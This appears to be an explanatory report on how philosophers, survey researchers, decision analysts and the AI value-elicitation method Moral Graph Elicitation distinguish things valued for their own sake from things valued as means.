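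Now suppose the sequence goes on forever without the enjoyment, and each event is good only because of the next. We have already counted the first event's value under the second, the second's under the third, and so on. That leaves no value to count for any event, so the whole sequence is worth nothing. An event can't get more value from its effects than all the good effects in its world have in total, so none of these events is good as a means.

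Someone who believes in endless chains could object that this way of counting never adds derived value to the total. But if being a means gave an event extra value, whatever the value of its result, that extra value would be nonderivative. The chain would then meet the regress argument's requirement that it contain nonderivative value.

A simpler reason to doubt endless chains is that nothing in them explains why anything is good. If all we know is that each thing is good if and only if the next one is, then everything in the chain might be good, or everything might be worthless. Circles have the same problem. If a man works only in order to eat, and eats only in order to work, both activities may be pointless. A defender could answer that each item has an explanation and that no further explanation is needed. Philosophers make the same reply to the argument that the universe must have had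 a first cause, and they have never agreed about whether it is adequate.

Even if the regress argument succeeds, it doesn't show that anything is good, since someone who thinks everything is worthless will reject the first step. It also doesn't show that every chain of reasons ends in the same thing. Dewey's woman could give up the lake for her safety today and risk her safety for a drowning child tomorrow, and each chain could still have an end.

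### Is anything simply good?

Geach objected that things are good only relative to a kind. If a thing is a yellow bird, it is a bird and it is yellow, and since birds are animals, it is also a yellow animal. But we can't divide "she is a good singer" into "she is a singer" and "she is good", or infer from the fact that singers are people that she is a good person. Thomson's version, from 1997, is that whatever is good is good *in some way*, so nothing is "just plain good". She thinks Moore supposed that some things are.

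Tucker agrees with Thomson that no single property belongs to good toasters, good tennis players and everything else that is good in any respect. Such a property would be absurd, because everything would have it. Even a thing that was good in no other respect would be a good counterexample to the claim that everything is good in some respect. But Tucker denies that Moore's ethics depends on this property. In a preface for a second edition of *Principia Ethica*, Moore wrote that he was concerned with only one of the things people mean by "good", and that what mattered most about it was that it depends only on a thing's intrinsic nature. Zimmerman similarly replies that Moore's intrinsic goodness is a way of being good, namely a kind of moral goodness. He uses "moral" in a broad sense, in which pleasure is morally good if morality requires us to favour it.

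According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mahrad Almotahari and Adam Hosein revived Geach's challenge in 2015. They argued that if "good" could stand alone as "yellow" does, it could also do so within phrases like "a good singer", and that the linguistic evidence shows it can't. Poppy Mankowitz replied in 2024 that the evidence favours Moore. In her view "good" has a moral and a non-moral sense, and the moral sense is not relative to any kind, standard or end. If she is right, "it is good that the child is happy" can be a complete claim, even though "good singer" works as Geach said. That would answer the charge that Moore's claims make no sense, but linguistic evidence can't show that any of them is true.

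### Valuing without a further reason

Neither Beardsley's attack nor the argument about "good" casts doubt on the psychological claim that people value some things for their own sake. Even if nothing had intrinsic value, a woman who plays chess for its own sake would still do so, just as a miser really does love money. Thomson's objection would matter here only if valuing a thing meant believing it to be "just plain good". The accounts of valuing that Tenen describes concern desires and reasons, and none of them requires this belief.

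Dewey's view bears on psychology, because he was describing how people form and change their ends. But he didn't deny that people value things for their own sake. He thought they prize many things directly, and can prize even a tool in itself, as when they admire one that is finely balanced. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he argues that every school subject, arithmetic as much as poetry, ought at some time to be "appreciated on its own account". He thought a pupil who has never enjoyed arithmetic for itself will make poorer use of it as a means.

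His view is a problem for the stronger psychological claim that each person has a settled list of ends and consults it when choosing means. If the man buying a suit were asked beforehand how much he cared about style for its own sake, he might answer sincerely and then answer differently after an afternoon in the shops. Both answers could be true when he gave them, because the shopping might have changed what he valued.

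## How surveys and decision analysts ask people to separate ends from means

If people's ends can change during an afternoon's shopping, their answers about those ends may depend on when a researcher asks. Their answers also depend on the question, since some questions that seem to be about ends are really about importance, or about what matters in one particular decision.

### Ranking two lists of values

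The American psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a survey of 36 values, half of which he called "terminal" and half "instrumental". The terminal values include happiness, wisdom, true friendship and salvation, each with a short explanation. For example, the University of Delaware's *Instrumental and Terminal Values Worksheet* (2017), which adapts Rokeach's work, defines wisdom as "a mature understanding of life". The instrumental values are adjectives such as "honest" and "logical". Respondents rank the values on each list by importance. In the University of Colorado's adapted *Rokeach Values Survey*, they tick the five most important values on each list and then rank those five.

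Rokeach's terms don't match the philosophical ones. His terminal values are conditions that a person or a society could be in, and his instrumental values are ways of behaving. He put honesty on the instrumental list because it is a way of behaving, but a person can value honest behaviour for its own sake. Suppose a shopkeeper is honest only because it is good for business, while one of her customers would return an overpayment that nobody would notice. Both might rank honesty first, and a researcher couldn't tell from their answers that only the customer values it as an end.

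The terminal list has the opposite problem, since it includes things that people often want as means. Many people want national security, explained as protection from attack, because attacks kill people, and some want social recognition, explained as respect and admiration, because it helps their careers.

The survey measures how important people consider each value, not its final or intrinsic value. The division between the lists is closer to the philosophical question of what kind of thing has value. Because people rank each list separately, their answers don't show whether they care more about honesty or happiness.

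The division could still matter if people responded differently to the two kinds of value. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, tested this with Wolfgang Bilsky. They used smallest space analysis, a statistical technique that places each value on a map so that values people rate similarly lie close together. In *Toward a universal psychological structure of human values*, they classified values by whether the goal was terminal or instrumental, and by the motives and interests each value served. Their follow-up, *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990), reports that the terminal and instrumental values could be told apart in every sample.

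This is some support for Rokeach's division, but the survey's format may explain part of the result. The survey lists terminal values as nouns and instrumental values separately as adjectives, which could affect how people rate them. Even a real difference in ratings wouldn't show that anyone values honesty for the sake of happiness.

The distinction became less important in Schwartz's later work. *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992) used evidence from 20 countries to identify two basic dimensions that organise people's values. One contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other concern for oneself with concern for others, so neither separates ends from means. Schwartz's survey, which McGraw Hill's *What are your dominant values?* reproduces, still has two lists, but people rate every value in both lists as a "guiding principle" in their lives. He came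 to define values as desirable goals that apply across situations, a definition that fits honesty as well as happiness.

### Asking why someone cares

Decision analysts help people choose between alternatives by judging each one against a list of objectives. They separate ends from means because if the list contains both an end and a means to it, the same benefit counts twice.

In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Ralph Keeney divides objectives into two kinds. A fundamental objective is important to someone "in and of itself", whereas a means objective is important only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. To sort them, Keeney tells people to ask why they care about each value. A textbook by Clemen and Reilly words the question as "Why Is That Important?", according to *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018).

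In Keeney's example, an oil pipeline company wants its contractors to follow authorised safety procedures. Its managers care about this because it helps to ensure quality construction, and they care about quality construction because it reduces accidents once the pipeline is running. They care about accidents because accidents can kill people, damage the environment, and shut the pipeline down, which raises repair costs and reduces revenue.

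Keeney counts loss of life, environmental damage, costs and revenue as fundamental objectives here. The managers should judge each proposed design by its effects on these, without giving extra credit for good construction or fewer accidents, because that would count the same benefits twice.

This resembles the philosophers' chain of "why" questions, but it can stop much sooner. Revenue can count as fundamental, even though few people think it is good for its own sake, because what the company later does with the money isn't part of this decision. Keeney's chapter *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) says that fundamental objectives should define why the decision maker is interested in that particular decision.

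Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, likewise describe fundamental objectives as ends "for the situation at hand". They point out that some people study only to improve their chances of a pay rise, while others enjoy knowing about the subject. For the first group, "increase my salary" is the fundamental objective, although they presumably want the money for something else. The method therefore identifies what a person treats as an end in one decision, and that end may not have final value for them outside that decision. It doesn't address intrinsic value, because the analyst never asks whether an objective's value depends on anything other than the objective itself.

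Keeney also tells people to ask whether each value is part of a more general one. In planning for floods, for example, a quick evacuation is a means to saving lives, but saving children's lives is part of saving lives. If an analyst asked only why each mattered, the answer might be "because it saves lives" both times. The analyst might then discard the goal of saving children's lives as a mere means.

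An objective can be both a means and an end. Protecting bear habitat is a way to increase the number of bears, but it may also support other animals and plants that people care about. Keeney allows both the habitat and the bear population to be fundamental objectives here, as long as nobody gives the habitat extra weight for the sake of the bears.

Asking "why" repeatedly can miss this. In *Your intrinsic values* (2023), an article on the website Clearer Thinking, Alex asks Jordan why playing the violin matters. Jordan says that it expresses emotions, which leads to catharsis and a deeper connection with oneself, and that these bring happiness and inner peace. Jordan values happiness and inner peace for their own sake, and the article concludes that they are the only things in the conversation that Jordan values intrinsically.

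That doesn't follow, because Jordan has given one reason for playing the violin and may have others. Alex never asks whether Jordan also loves playing for its own sake, as the cook loved her knives, or would still want to play if playing no longer brought peace or happiness.

"Why" questions also depend on what people think to mention. Bond and colleagues asked 84 business students to list the objectives that mattered in choosing a business school, and then to tick the relevant ones on a prepared list of 28. The 62 students who completed the task correctly had listed 7.4 objectives on average. They ticked 13.6, of which 7.6 matched nothing they had written. When they ranked the ticked objectives, 71% saw that their own list had left out at least one of their top five, and 10% had left out the most important one.

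Some students may have ticked an objective only because the list suggested it, but this seems less likely for an objective they ranked first. In a later experiment on choosing a summer internship, the researchers told students that their lists were probably incomplete and asked for more objectives. Students asked for at least nine more had about 12 in total on average, well short of the 19.6 that students eventually judged relevant.

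These results show that people overlook much of what they care about, but not that they confuse ends with means. Bond and colleagues deliberately didn't separate the two, reasoning that a means for one person may be an end for another.

### Imagining a thing without its effects

Greenberg asks people directly which things they value for their own sake. In his talk *Intrinsic Values* (2018), he calls these "intrinsic values", but in this report's terms he is asking about final value. His test is whether we would still value a thing if it caused nothing else. Money fails this test because most people would stop caring about it if hyperinflation made it impossible to buy anything with it. A wonderful experience passes because nobody needs a further benefit from it in order to value it.

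Unlike Moore's isolation test, this test sets aside only a thing's effects, so a thing can pass because of its history or its relations to other people.

Even imagining something without its effects is difficult. Someone who imagines owning a pile of gold coins they can't spend may still picture melting them down for a statue. Greenberg also warns against confusing an end with something that merely produces a pleasant feeling. Kittens playing with yarn are delightful, but he thinks they are probably not an intrinsic value, because few people would want to fill the universe with them. That test is too strict, because a man can cherish his grandmother's watch for its own sake without wanting there to be more watches.

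People can also mistake an end for a means. Greenberg has heard people say they do fun things to avoid burning out, or cultivate friendships because friends help them improve the world. He doubts these are their real reasons. He suspects they have come to believe, through friends or philosophy, that only one or two things are worth wanting as ends, and so persuade themselves that everything else they want is a means.

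Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) describes a study by Greenberg. Participants first read a short introduction to intrinsic value and took a quiz. Greenberg excluded anyone who answered fewer than two of the three questions correctly or couldn't give a definition compatible with his. Participants considered 60 items, such as "That I have children", and said whether they didn't value each one, valued it but not intrinsically, or valued it intrinsically, meaning that they would still value it even if they got no other benefits from it.

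This removed about 30% of the data, which suggests that many people can't apply the distinction reliably after a brief explanation. Of the 215 people who remained, 147 identified at least partly as effective altruists, members of a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. Greenberg had recruited participants through his own Facebook page, an effective altruism group, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The results are therefore weak evidence of how common each value is in the general population.

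He reported that 74% of his US sample said they valued their own happiness intrinsically, 63% said this of being loved, and 62% of being trusted. The figure was 57% for people's freedom to pursue what they choose, which Moore considered valuable only as a means.

The 26% who did not say they valued their own happiness as an end are harder to explain, since happiness is a standard example of one. Perhaps some want to be happy only because happy people are kinder or work better. But some probably misunderstood the question despite passing the quiz. Greenberg says that the idea confuses many people and that the answers are only correlated with what people really value as ends.

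Nearly all his items begin with "that", so they describe states of affairs. A father who loves his daughter can say that he values having children or the happiness of people he knows, but he can't say that he values *her*. The answers also can't show whether a value is intrinsic in Moore's sense. Someone who values being loved for its own sake would choose the same option whether they think its value depends on a relation to other people or belongs to a state of affairs that includes those people.

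In his talk, Greenberg also asked the audience to compare pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, the first world has 30 units of happiness, all belonging to one of its three inhabitants, and the second has 29.9 units, shared equally. Anyone who prefers the second world must care about something besides happiness, since it contains slightly less. In another pair, people in the happier world are connected to machines that convince them they are constantly winning the Nobel Prize, while people in the other world have mostly accurate beliefs. In one world of the last pair, a person has brutally harmed many others because this makes the world slightly happier on average.

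These comparisons are useful evidence against the view that a person cares only about the amount of happiness, but weaker evidence about what else the person values as an end. Someone who prefers the equal world may value equality for its own sake. They may instead be imagining resentment in the unequal world, which would be the same mistake as imagining a statue made from the gold coins, because the numbers are supposed to include any effect of resentment on happiness.

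While developing the final Intrinsic Values Test, Clearer Thinking (2019) asked 321 people in the United States how much they cared about 92 possible values. Conservatism was most strongly correlated with values about spirituality (r = 0.49), and progressivism with values about diversity (r = 0.38) and freedom (r = 0.34). The link between progressivism and freedom surprised many people, but most of the freedom statements concerned personal autonomy, such as being able to express oneself creatively. Clearer Thinking acknowledges that different wording might have changed the results. The list includes staying healthy for a long time and not wasting food, time or opportunities, both of which many people value at least partly as means.

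By 2023, 2,106 people had finished the test. In Zappable's recent interview *Spencer Greenberg on Valuism and the 12 Psychological Levers*, Greenberg says that almost nobody seems to have truly harmful intrinsic values, and that people do harm because of how they pursue their values. Surveys are poor evidence for this, because someone who enjoyed other people's suffering for its own sake might not realise it, and would have good reason not to admit it.

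*Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* (2023) raises a philosophical objection that applies to any test of this kind. It considers a procedure in which we first imagine a thing without any of its good consequences and then ask whether what remains is still good. The paper argues that ordinary people find this extraordinarily difficult, because completing the first step tends to prevent them from completing the second. Friendship is a plausible example. If we imagine a friendship that gives nobody any comfort, help or enjoyment, we may no longer be imagining a friendship, so we learn little about real friendship from our reaction. The paper concludes that we probably can't verify whether particular things are intrinsically good. Its argument concerns what *is* good, but someone trying to find out what she values for its own sake would face the same difficulty.

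### When a means comes to feel like an end

Psychologists have studied changes like the one Mill described in the love of money under the name "intrinsic motivation", which means experiencing an activity as its own end. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that this happens when an activity and its goal fuse in a person's mind. They treat fusion as a matter of degree and expect it to be stronger when:

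- the activity and the goal have often occurred together;
- the connection between them is unique;
- they seem similar;
- the goal follows soon after the activity.

For example, a man who takes up running to relax should come to experience running more as an end if he relaxes whenever he runs, has no other way of relaxing, and feels better as soon as he sets off.

Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach tested the effect of a reward's timing in experiments published the same year. People who received a bonus for a task sooner were more intrinsically motivated to do the task than people who received it later or not at all. Earlier rewards made the activity itself a more positive experience, but didn't make people consider its outcome more important.

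Experiencing an activity as an end is different from valuing it as one. *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, a review by Fishbach and Woolley, describes an employee so immersed in pursuing a bonus that the work probably feels like an end in itself. But if the company cancelled the bonus, the employee might lose all interest in the work. Conversely, someone can keep a promise for its own sake and find doing so tedious. So measures of intrinsic motivation can't show which activities have final value for a person. Despite the name, they are also unrelated to Moore's intrinsic value.

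The theory may still help explain why refusing a substitute is an unreliable sign of final value. If an activity is the only way to reach a goal, people should be more likely to experience it as an end, even if they would give it up as soon as they had another way. Because fusion comes in degrees, a survey that offers only "intrinsically" and "not intrinsically" may also force people to choose one when their experience lies in between.

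In *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation*, Barry Schwartz and Wrzesniewski (2019) argue that the usual contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation leaves out too much. They object to the traditional picture, in which people do things only to get pleasure and the relation between means and ends is essentially arbitrary. They propose excellence as a goal. A violinist may not enjoy spending an hour on scales. She could earn the same money by waiting tables, but she can't achieve excellence at the violin by some unrelated route. Asking whether she enjoys scales wouldn't reveal that her practice is both a means to playing well and part of a life devoted to the violin.

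More recently, *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time Culture and Goal Domains* investigated whether people abandon their New Year's resolutions because they lack intrinsic motivation. Such research can show whether people who experience exercise as an end persist for longer, but not whether they can reliably tell their ends from their means. Researchers could partly test this by asking people what they value for its own sake and then seeing whether they still want it when its benefits have gone.

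## How an AI interview method screens out merely instrumental criteria

The surveys and questionnaires above leave people to work out for themselves which of their values are ends. Moral Graph Elicitation gives most of that work to a language model, which interviews people about what matters to them in a particular situation and is designed to leave out whatever they care about only as a means. Its developers, at a research organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, want to use the results to guide how AI systems behave. Much of the theory comes from one of them, Joe Edelman, who began working on it when people still had to conduct such interviews themselves.

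### Focused and diffuse reasons

Edelman starts from what people pay attention to when they choose. He uses "policy" to mean something a person does regularly, or whenever a certain situation comes up, without weighing the costs and benefits each time. Taking out the rubbish on Tuesdays is an ordinary policy. Looking for kind words when giving feedback is an *attentional policy*, because it concerns what the person looks for when deciding what to say. These policies compete for limited attention, so someone who concentrates on being humble has less left for being funny.

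In Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft for an online textbook, Edelman imagines someone who hasn't been honest with a friend and feels bad about it. On Monday they meet, and he tells the truth to clear the air. He then notices benefits he hadn't expected: the friendship feels stronger, he finds it easier to think of what to say, and his friend turns out to be helpful. By Tuesday he has decided to be honest in all his relationships because so many good things seem to come with it, rather than for any one reason.

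Edelman prefers to say that the man's honesty had a focused purpose on Monday and "diffuse, untracked benefits" on Tuesday. The benefits are untracked because the man no longer checks whether his honesty is producing any particular result. Edelman rejects the more natural description, that honesty had instrumental value for the man on Monday and intrinsic value on Tuesday, because he doubts that anyone can systematically separate instrumental from intrinsic values.

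Honesty for a political cause belongs in the same category as Monday's honesty. Another character in the draft, Andrew, thinks dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies and tries to set an example. Being honest then improves his mood and his relationships, and he gradually stops thinking about the example he is setting. His honesty, which at first depended on a theory about society, comes to depend on a growing number of reasons he knows from experience.

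Edelman argues that policies with diffuse benefits are at the centre of what people find meaningful, but he admits the match isn't perfect. Brenda has a profound moment watching a bird at her feeder but doesn't know how to repeat it, so she can't make a policy of it. Carla is open with her friends so automatically that she never has to attend to it. Edelman accepts that his category leaves out both cases, because he is most interested in what people have judged worth their limited attention.

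Despite his doubts about the distinction, he thinks the requirement of diffuse benefits removes what other philosophers might call instrumental values. His examples are things people do to fit in with friends, achieve a specific goal, spread a social vision or get good sensations. The last is surprising, since pleasure is the standard example of something people want for its own sake.

### Instrumental and constitutive judgements

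In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) no longer relies only on how many benefits a policy has, but also asks what kind of judgement led the person to adopt it. He wanted an alternative to "revealed preference", the practice of inferring what benefits people from what they choose. For example, a man may buy a car only because his town has made it impossible to get to work without one, and the sales record won't show that he would rather have walked.

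The paper compares three policies:

- A driver watches the road because she doesn't want to crash.
- An employee speaks carefully at work because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely.
- A woman decides to be more honest with her friends after telling one of them about a struggle. The friendship has felt closer since then, and the friend has been unexpectedly helpful.

All three people have noticed benefits but draw different conclusions from them. The driver and the employee conclude that their policies are prudent or necessary, given what would happen otherwise. Edelman calls this an instrumental judgement. The woman takes the benefits as evidence for a much larger claim, that honesty is part of a good friendship or at least "naturally goes together with" it. Edelman calls this a constitutive judgement. To make one, she might ask whether friendship is possible without honesty, or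 whether a friendship without it would be lesser in some way.

Edelman thinks people make constitutive judgements partly to save effort. Once the woman has decided that honesty belongs in friendship, she doesn't have to calculate its costs and benefits in every conversation. She can still be wrong, but she will reconsider only if she comes to think she has misread the overall pattern. She could lose one of the benefits, such as her friend's help, without changing her mind. The driver's judgement, by contrast, depends on a fairly complete account of costs and benefits.

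The same job can involve both kinds of policy. A scientist may regard intellectual humility as part of doing science well and also track citations to get tenure. Edelman would count only the humility as one of the scientist's values.

Edelman also thinks a person can have a value without acting on it in a given choice. His example is Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children, and who says she believes in taking responsibility for her family. Edelman would check whether she really has that value, then ask which options she considered. He would expect a wide variety if she had been looking for ways to take responsibility, and a narrower list if she had been looking for any job that would feed her family. This test seems unfair to people in desperate situations, who may have a short list whatever they were looking for.

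### Edelman's tests

An interviewer first has to find out whether the person has the policy. According to Edelman, someone who looks for chances to be vulnerable should be able to name several recent ones, including some she didn't take. She should also know when vulnerability is out of place, for example when giving a stranger directions. The interviewer then asks questions meant to show what kind of judgement lies behind the policy.

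| Question | Sign of an instrumental judgement | Sign of a constitutive judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this a wise thing to attend to here? | A few reasons, all pointing to one result | Many unconnected reasons, and a sense that there are more to discover |
| What if those reasons no longer applied? | She would attend to something else and feel better off | She would keep the policy |
| Would you let a clone do it, or automate the result? | Yes, gladly | No, she wants to do it herself |
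| While doing it, do you also watch whether it is working? | Yes, so that she can change course | No, it has her whole attention |

The driver's reasons are all about avoiding a crash, so she might be happy to look at the scenery if the car could drive itself safely. The honest woman would presumably not send a clone to confide in her friends, even if it brought her the same closeness and help. Edelman says that when hiring, he began to look for colleagues who were excited about the same long-term trends as he was. His teams now seem more likely to stay together, but he says he would still hire this way if he knew they were no more likely to.

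A question about a policy without its benefits is much like Greenberg's test and can be just as hard to answer. The questions about clones and attention are more concrete and may help when the imagined case is too strange to judge.

Edelman reports that the different signs "almost always coincide", but he gives no data. They might conflict for a nurse who double-checks every dose for one reason, to avoid hurting patients, and who closely monitors whether her checks catch errors. By the first and last questions, her policy is instrumental. But she may also think such care is part of being a good nurse, and refuse to leave it to anyone else. The paper has no rule for combining conflicting answers.

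In 2021 Edelman hoped that conducting hundreds of these interviews by hand would teach researchers how to automate them. He said he was not proposing the manual interviews as a practical way to collect data on a large scale.

### Values as criteria that are "not merely instrumental"

Two years later the Meaning Alignment Institute used GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to run a version of the interview. OpenAI also funded the project. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman describe it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to produce an "alignment target", a body of data that engineers can turn into an objective for training an AI model. They argue that it should consist of values, because people's preferences reflect only the options they know about and their goals are often just strategies for pursuing what they value.

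The interview method starts from a definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". The definition is attributed to the philosopher Charles Taylor, who wrote in 1977 about how people use values as a language for evaluating their options, in which one option can be noble and another mundane, or one beautiful and another drab. To count as a value, a criterion must involve something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish", something they find "intrinsically beautiful, good, or true".

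Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You look for one that is open and offers the intimacy you value when you talk to people. Only intimacy counts as a value. You need the restaurant to be open, but its opening hours have nothing to do with what you cherish. Intimacy is also useful here, since it will help the two of you reconnect, but the definition excludes only criteria that are *merely* instrumental.

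In a footnote, Klingefjord and his co-authors concede that these distinctions are "a bit vague" and say that a proper defence of the contrast between intrinsic and instrumental is beyond their scope. Edelman's early doubt about the contrast therefore remains unanswered, even though the definition now depends on that contrast.

The 2024 paper then refines the definition by calling an attentional policy *constitutive* if it isn't merely instrumental to the choice. The paper uses this term because the person considers attending to it part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. This is broader than Edelman's 2021 example, in which honesty was part of a good friendship. The 2024 paper also omits his questions about clones and divided attention.

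The interview records each value on a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of attentional policies. The list matters most, because people who use the same word may attend to different things. For example, three of the sample cards could all be called honesty. Someone with the first looks for doubts about a claim that arise from the limits of their methods. Someone with the second looks for precise phrasings that the listener won't misunderstand. Someone with the third notices bodily sensations that show whether they fully endorse what they are saying. In his talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord tells the audience they can ignore the title and summary.

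### What happens in the interview

Participants in the 2023 trial chose one of three questions that somebody might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and wants to know what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at his computer. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters used when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Participants told the chatbot interviewing them what they thought ChatGPT should consider in its answer.

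Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot can then ask what good thing the rule is meant to make possible. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the trial, gives the example of someone who says that the girl should talk to her local religious leader. The value behind this rule might be that she should have wise mentors in her life. If a participant can't answer, the chatbot can ask for a story about a time they lived by the value, or ask about someone they admire for it and what that person would pay attention to.

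Once the chatbot has a list of attentional policies, its instructions are to "sanity check" that they are constitutive for the participant and not merely instrumental. A separate prompt then turns the list into a card, which the participant can edit.

Klingefjord and his colleagues describe the check in a single sentence. They omit the interview prompts for brevity and refer readers to the project's public code, so the paper doesn't include the wording of the check. It also doesn't explain whether the chatbot asks the participant or decides for itself from the conversation. The difference matters because a participant has a chance to disagree if the chatbot asks, "Would you still care about this if it didn't help?", but may never know if it silently drops a criterion.

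Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes a chatbot that also double-checks that it isn't planting values in people's minds or settling for one that "just sounds good". This check guards against a different mistake, since a value the participant had never acted on could fail it without being instrumental.

The method described in the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design document from August 2023, tries to exclude collective goals and "bad values", such as white supremacy, as well as merely instrumental criteria. These further exclusions need a separate justification, since a racist may want his group to dominate for its own sake. The institute argues that participants are looking for the wisest response, not the one that gives their own group power. It also warns against using the method to settle disputes in which one side has to lose.

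In such cases the chatbot looks for a more relatable motive, such as protecting one's community, and asks whether this is what the participant really cares about. The institute's October report acknowledges that some rules don't rest on any value, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the participant. This helps the method include nearly everyone, but a card may record something the participant would never have mentioned without the chatbot's questions.

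### The trial with 500 Americans

The institute recruited 500 people representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Half finished within 15 minutes. According to Klingefjord and his colleagues, 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". After the software merged cards that expressed the same value, 85 values remained.

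GPT-4 then wrote short stories about a person who used to choose by one value and now chose by another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. In one story about motivation, someone who used to rely on discipline comes to think that curiosity does more for personal growth. When most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers linked the two values, producing a "moral graph" with 85 values and 100 links. The October report, on the same trial, counted 71 possible links with enough votes to consider and dropped two because people disagreed about which value was wiser.

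About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. Among participants whose card the software replaced with an equivalent existing one, 95% felt that the replacement represented them well. People whose first message sounded ideological were no less likely than others to say that their values expressed what they cared about.

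None of these figures measures how well the method screens out merely instrumental criteria. Neither the paper nor the October report gives the number of criteria that the check rejected, and neither compares the chatbot's verdicts with anyone else's. The 97% figure shows that the interviews almost always ended with a card, but it would be just as high if the chatbot had approved every criterion without checking any of them.

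Participants' approval is weak evidence too, because people often care a lot about means. A father who wants ChatGPT to help his son pass exams might endorse a card about homework even if he values homework only for the grades. To measure the filter's accuracy, trained interviewers could ask the same participants Edelman's questions about the criteria the chatbot kept and the ones it dropped, without knowing which were which.

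Even an accurate filter would record only what people valued on the day of the interview. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the ten teams it funded found that the public's views changed often. In the institute's trial, 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking. The conversation may have helped them discover what they already valued, but it may also have changed their values, as an afternoon of shopping for a suit changed those of the man in Dewey's example.

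### "Acquiring wealth"

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) included the filter in a larger programme to make AI systems, and the companies, markets and governments around them, serve what people value. They argue that this requires "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value without deciding which values are correct. They compare such a model to a grammar, which determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone should say.

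One way to limit what counts as a value is to require that values be criteria constitutive of living well. On this view, the paper explains, an interviewer should leave out anything "merely instrumental to some further end", such as "acquiring wealth", and keep whatever is integral to flourishing in some area of life. The paper cites Moral Graph Elicitation as a method that does this.

Wealth is a more controversial example than a restaurant's opening hours, because some people build their lives around getting rich. Under the 2024 definition, a criterion qualifies if the person considers attending to it part of living well, so a businessman who thought this about making money could list it on his card. The chatbot would therefore have to question him about it, because if it had learned that wealth is only a means, it would wrongly discard his criterion.

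Edelman and his co-authors also complain that a ranking of preferences can't show why people want things. They give three examples: valuing honesty because it makes trust possible, valuing family as part of a flourishing life, and prioritizing health to be there for one's children. The filter would keep family, but it would apparently drop health if being there for the children is the person's only reason for prioritizing it. Honesty is harder to classify, since trust could be a result of honesty or part of what makes honesty worthwhile.

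Another proposal in the same paper almost reverses the filter. The philosopher David Velleman suggests that people come to recognise something as a value when it proves beneficial from many points of view. Honesty qualifies because it tends to be useful to different people at different times. On this view, sufficiently broad usefulness counts in favour of something being a value. This is close to Edelman's original idea that Tuesday's honesty differs from Monday's because its benefits are more diffuse.

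### Collecting statements without a filter

Both papers contrast the interviews with Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2023. In ordinary Constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, and a language model uses the list to compare possible responses during training. In the collective version, members of the public submit statements on Pol.is and vote on one another's statements. Those with the broadest support become the principles.

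This process includes no question about why people support a statement. Klingefjord and his colleagues list results such as "The AI should not give advice" and "The AI should always do the right thing", and object that some look like policies, some like goals and some like vague aspirations. Edelman and his co-authors make the same complaint about "The AI should be fun", which they think nobody could apply consistently in different situations.

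Suppose two people vote for the statement that AI should not give advice. One fears that bad medical advice will hurt somebody, and the other thinks that making up one's own mind is part of living well. The platform records the same vote for both. In Moral Graph Elicitation, the chatbot would question the first person until it found something he wanted to uphold, perhaps care for people who are ill. The second person could get a card about helping people decide for themselves.

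The criticism is partly unfair. The institute repeated the Anthropic study with the same question, which invited people to "pick rules for our AI chatbot", so their proposing rules is unsurprising. Instrumental criteria can also be indispensable. Someone who chose a restaurant only for its intimacy might arrive to find it closed, and a medical chatbot needs to get doses right whether or not anyone values accurate arithmetic for its own sake. If an alignment target contains only what people value for its own sake, the model has to learn how to achieve those things from another source.

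The institute compared the methods by running two Pol.is studies with 300 Americans each, one on the original question and one on the Christian girl's. Moral Graph Elicitation scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether people trusted the process and whether their submissions expressed what they cared about. However, the team that invented the method ran the comparison, and interview participants also had a long conversation about themselves, received a card written for them and read stories about moral growth. Any of these could explain the higher scores, so the comparison doesn't show that people prefer to have their merely instrumental criteria removed.

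## Which distinction the AI method draws

A filter that removes "merely instrumental" criteria could be read as keeping what people value for its own sake, what they think is good because of its intrinsic properties, what they regard as part of living well, or habits that benefit them in ways they no longer track. Intimacy with a friend would pass under most of these readings, but a child's health, an old frying pan and a good night's sleep would each pass under only some.

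### Valued for its own sake

On the most natural reading, a criterion counts as a value if the person values it at least partly for its own sake. Klingefjord and colleagues encourage this reading when they require a value to matter beyond "the instrumental concerns of the choice itself". Edelman and colleagues likewise exclude whatever is merely instrumental to "some further end", which is how most philosophers would describe a mere means.

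Greenberg's survey asks people what they value for its own sake. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), he asked Edelman how Edelman's values differ from the things people value in this way, and Edelman said he wasn't sure they did.

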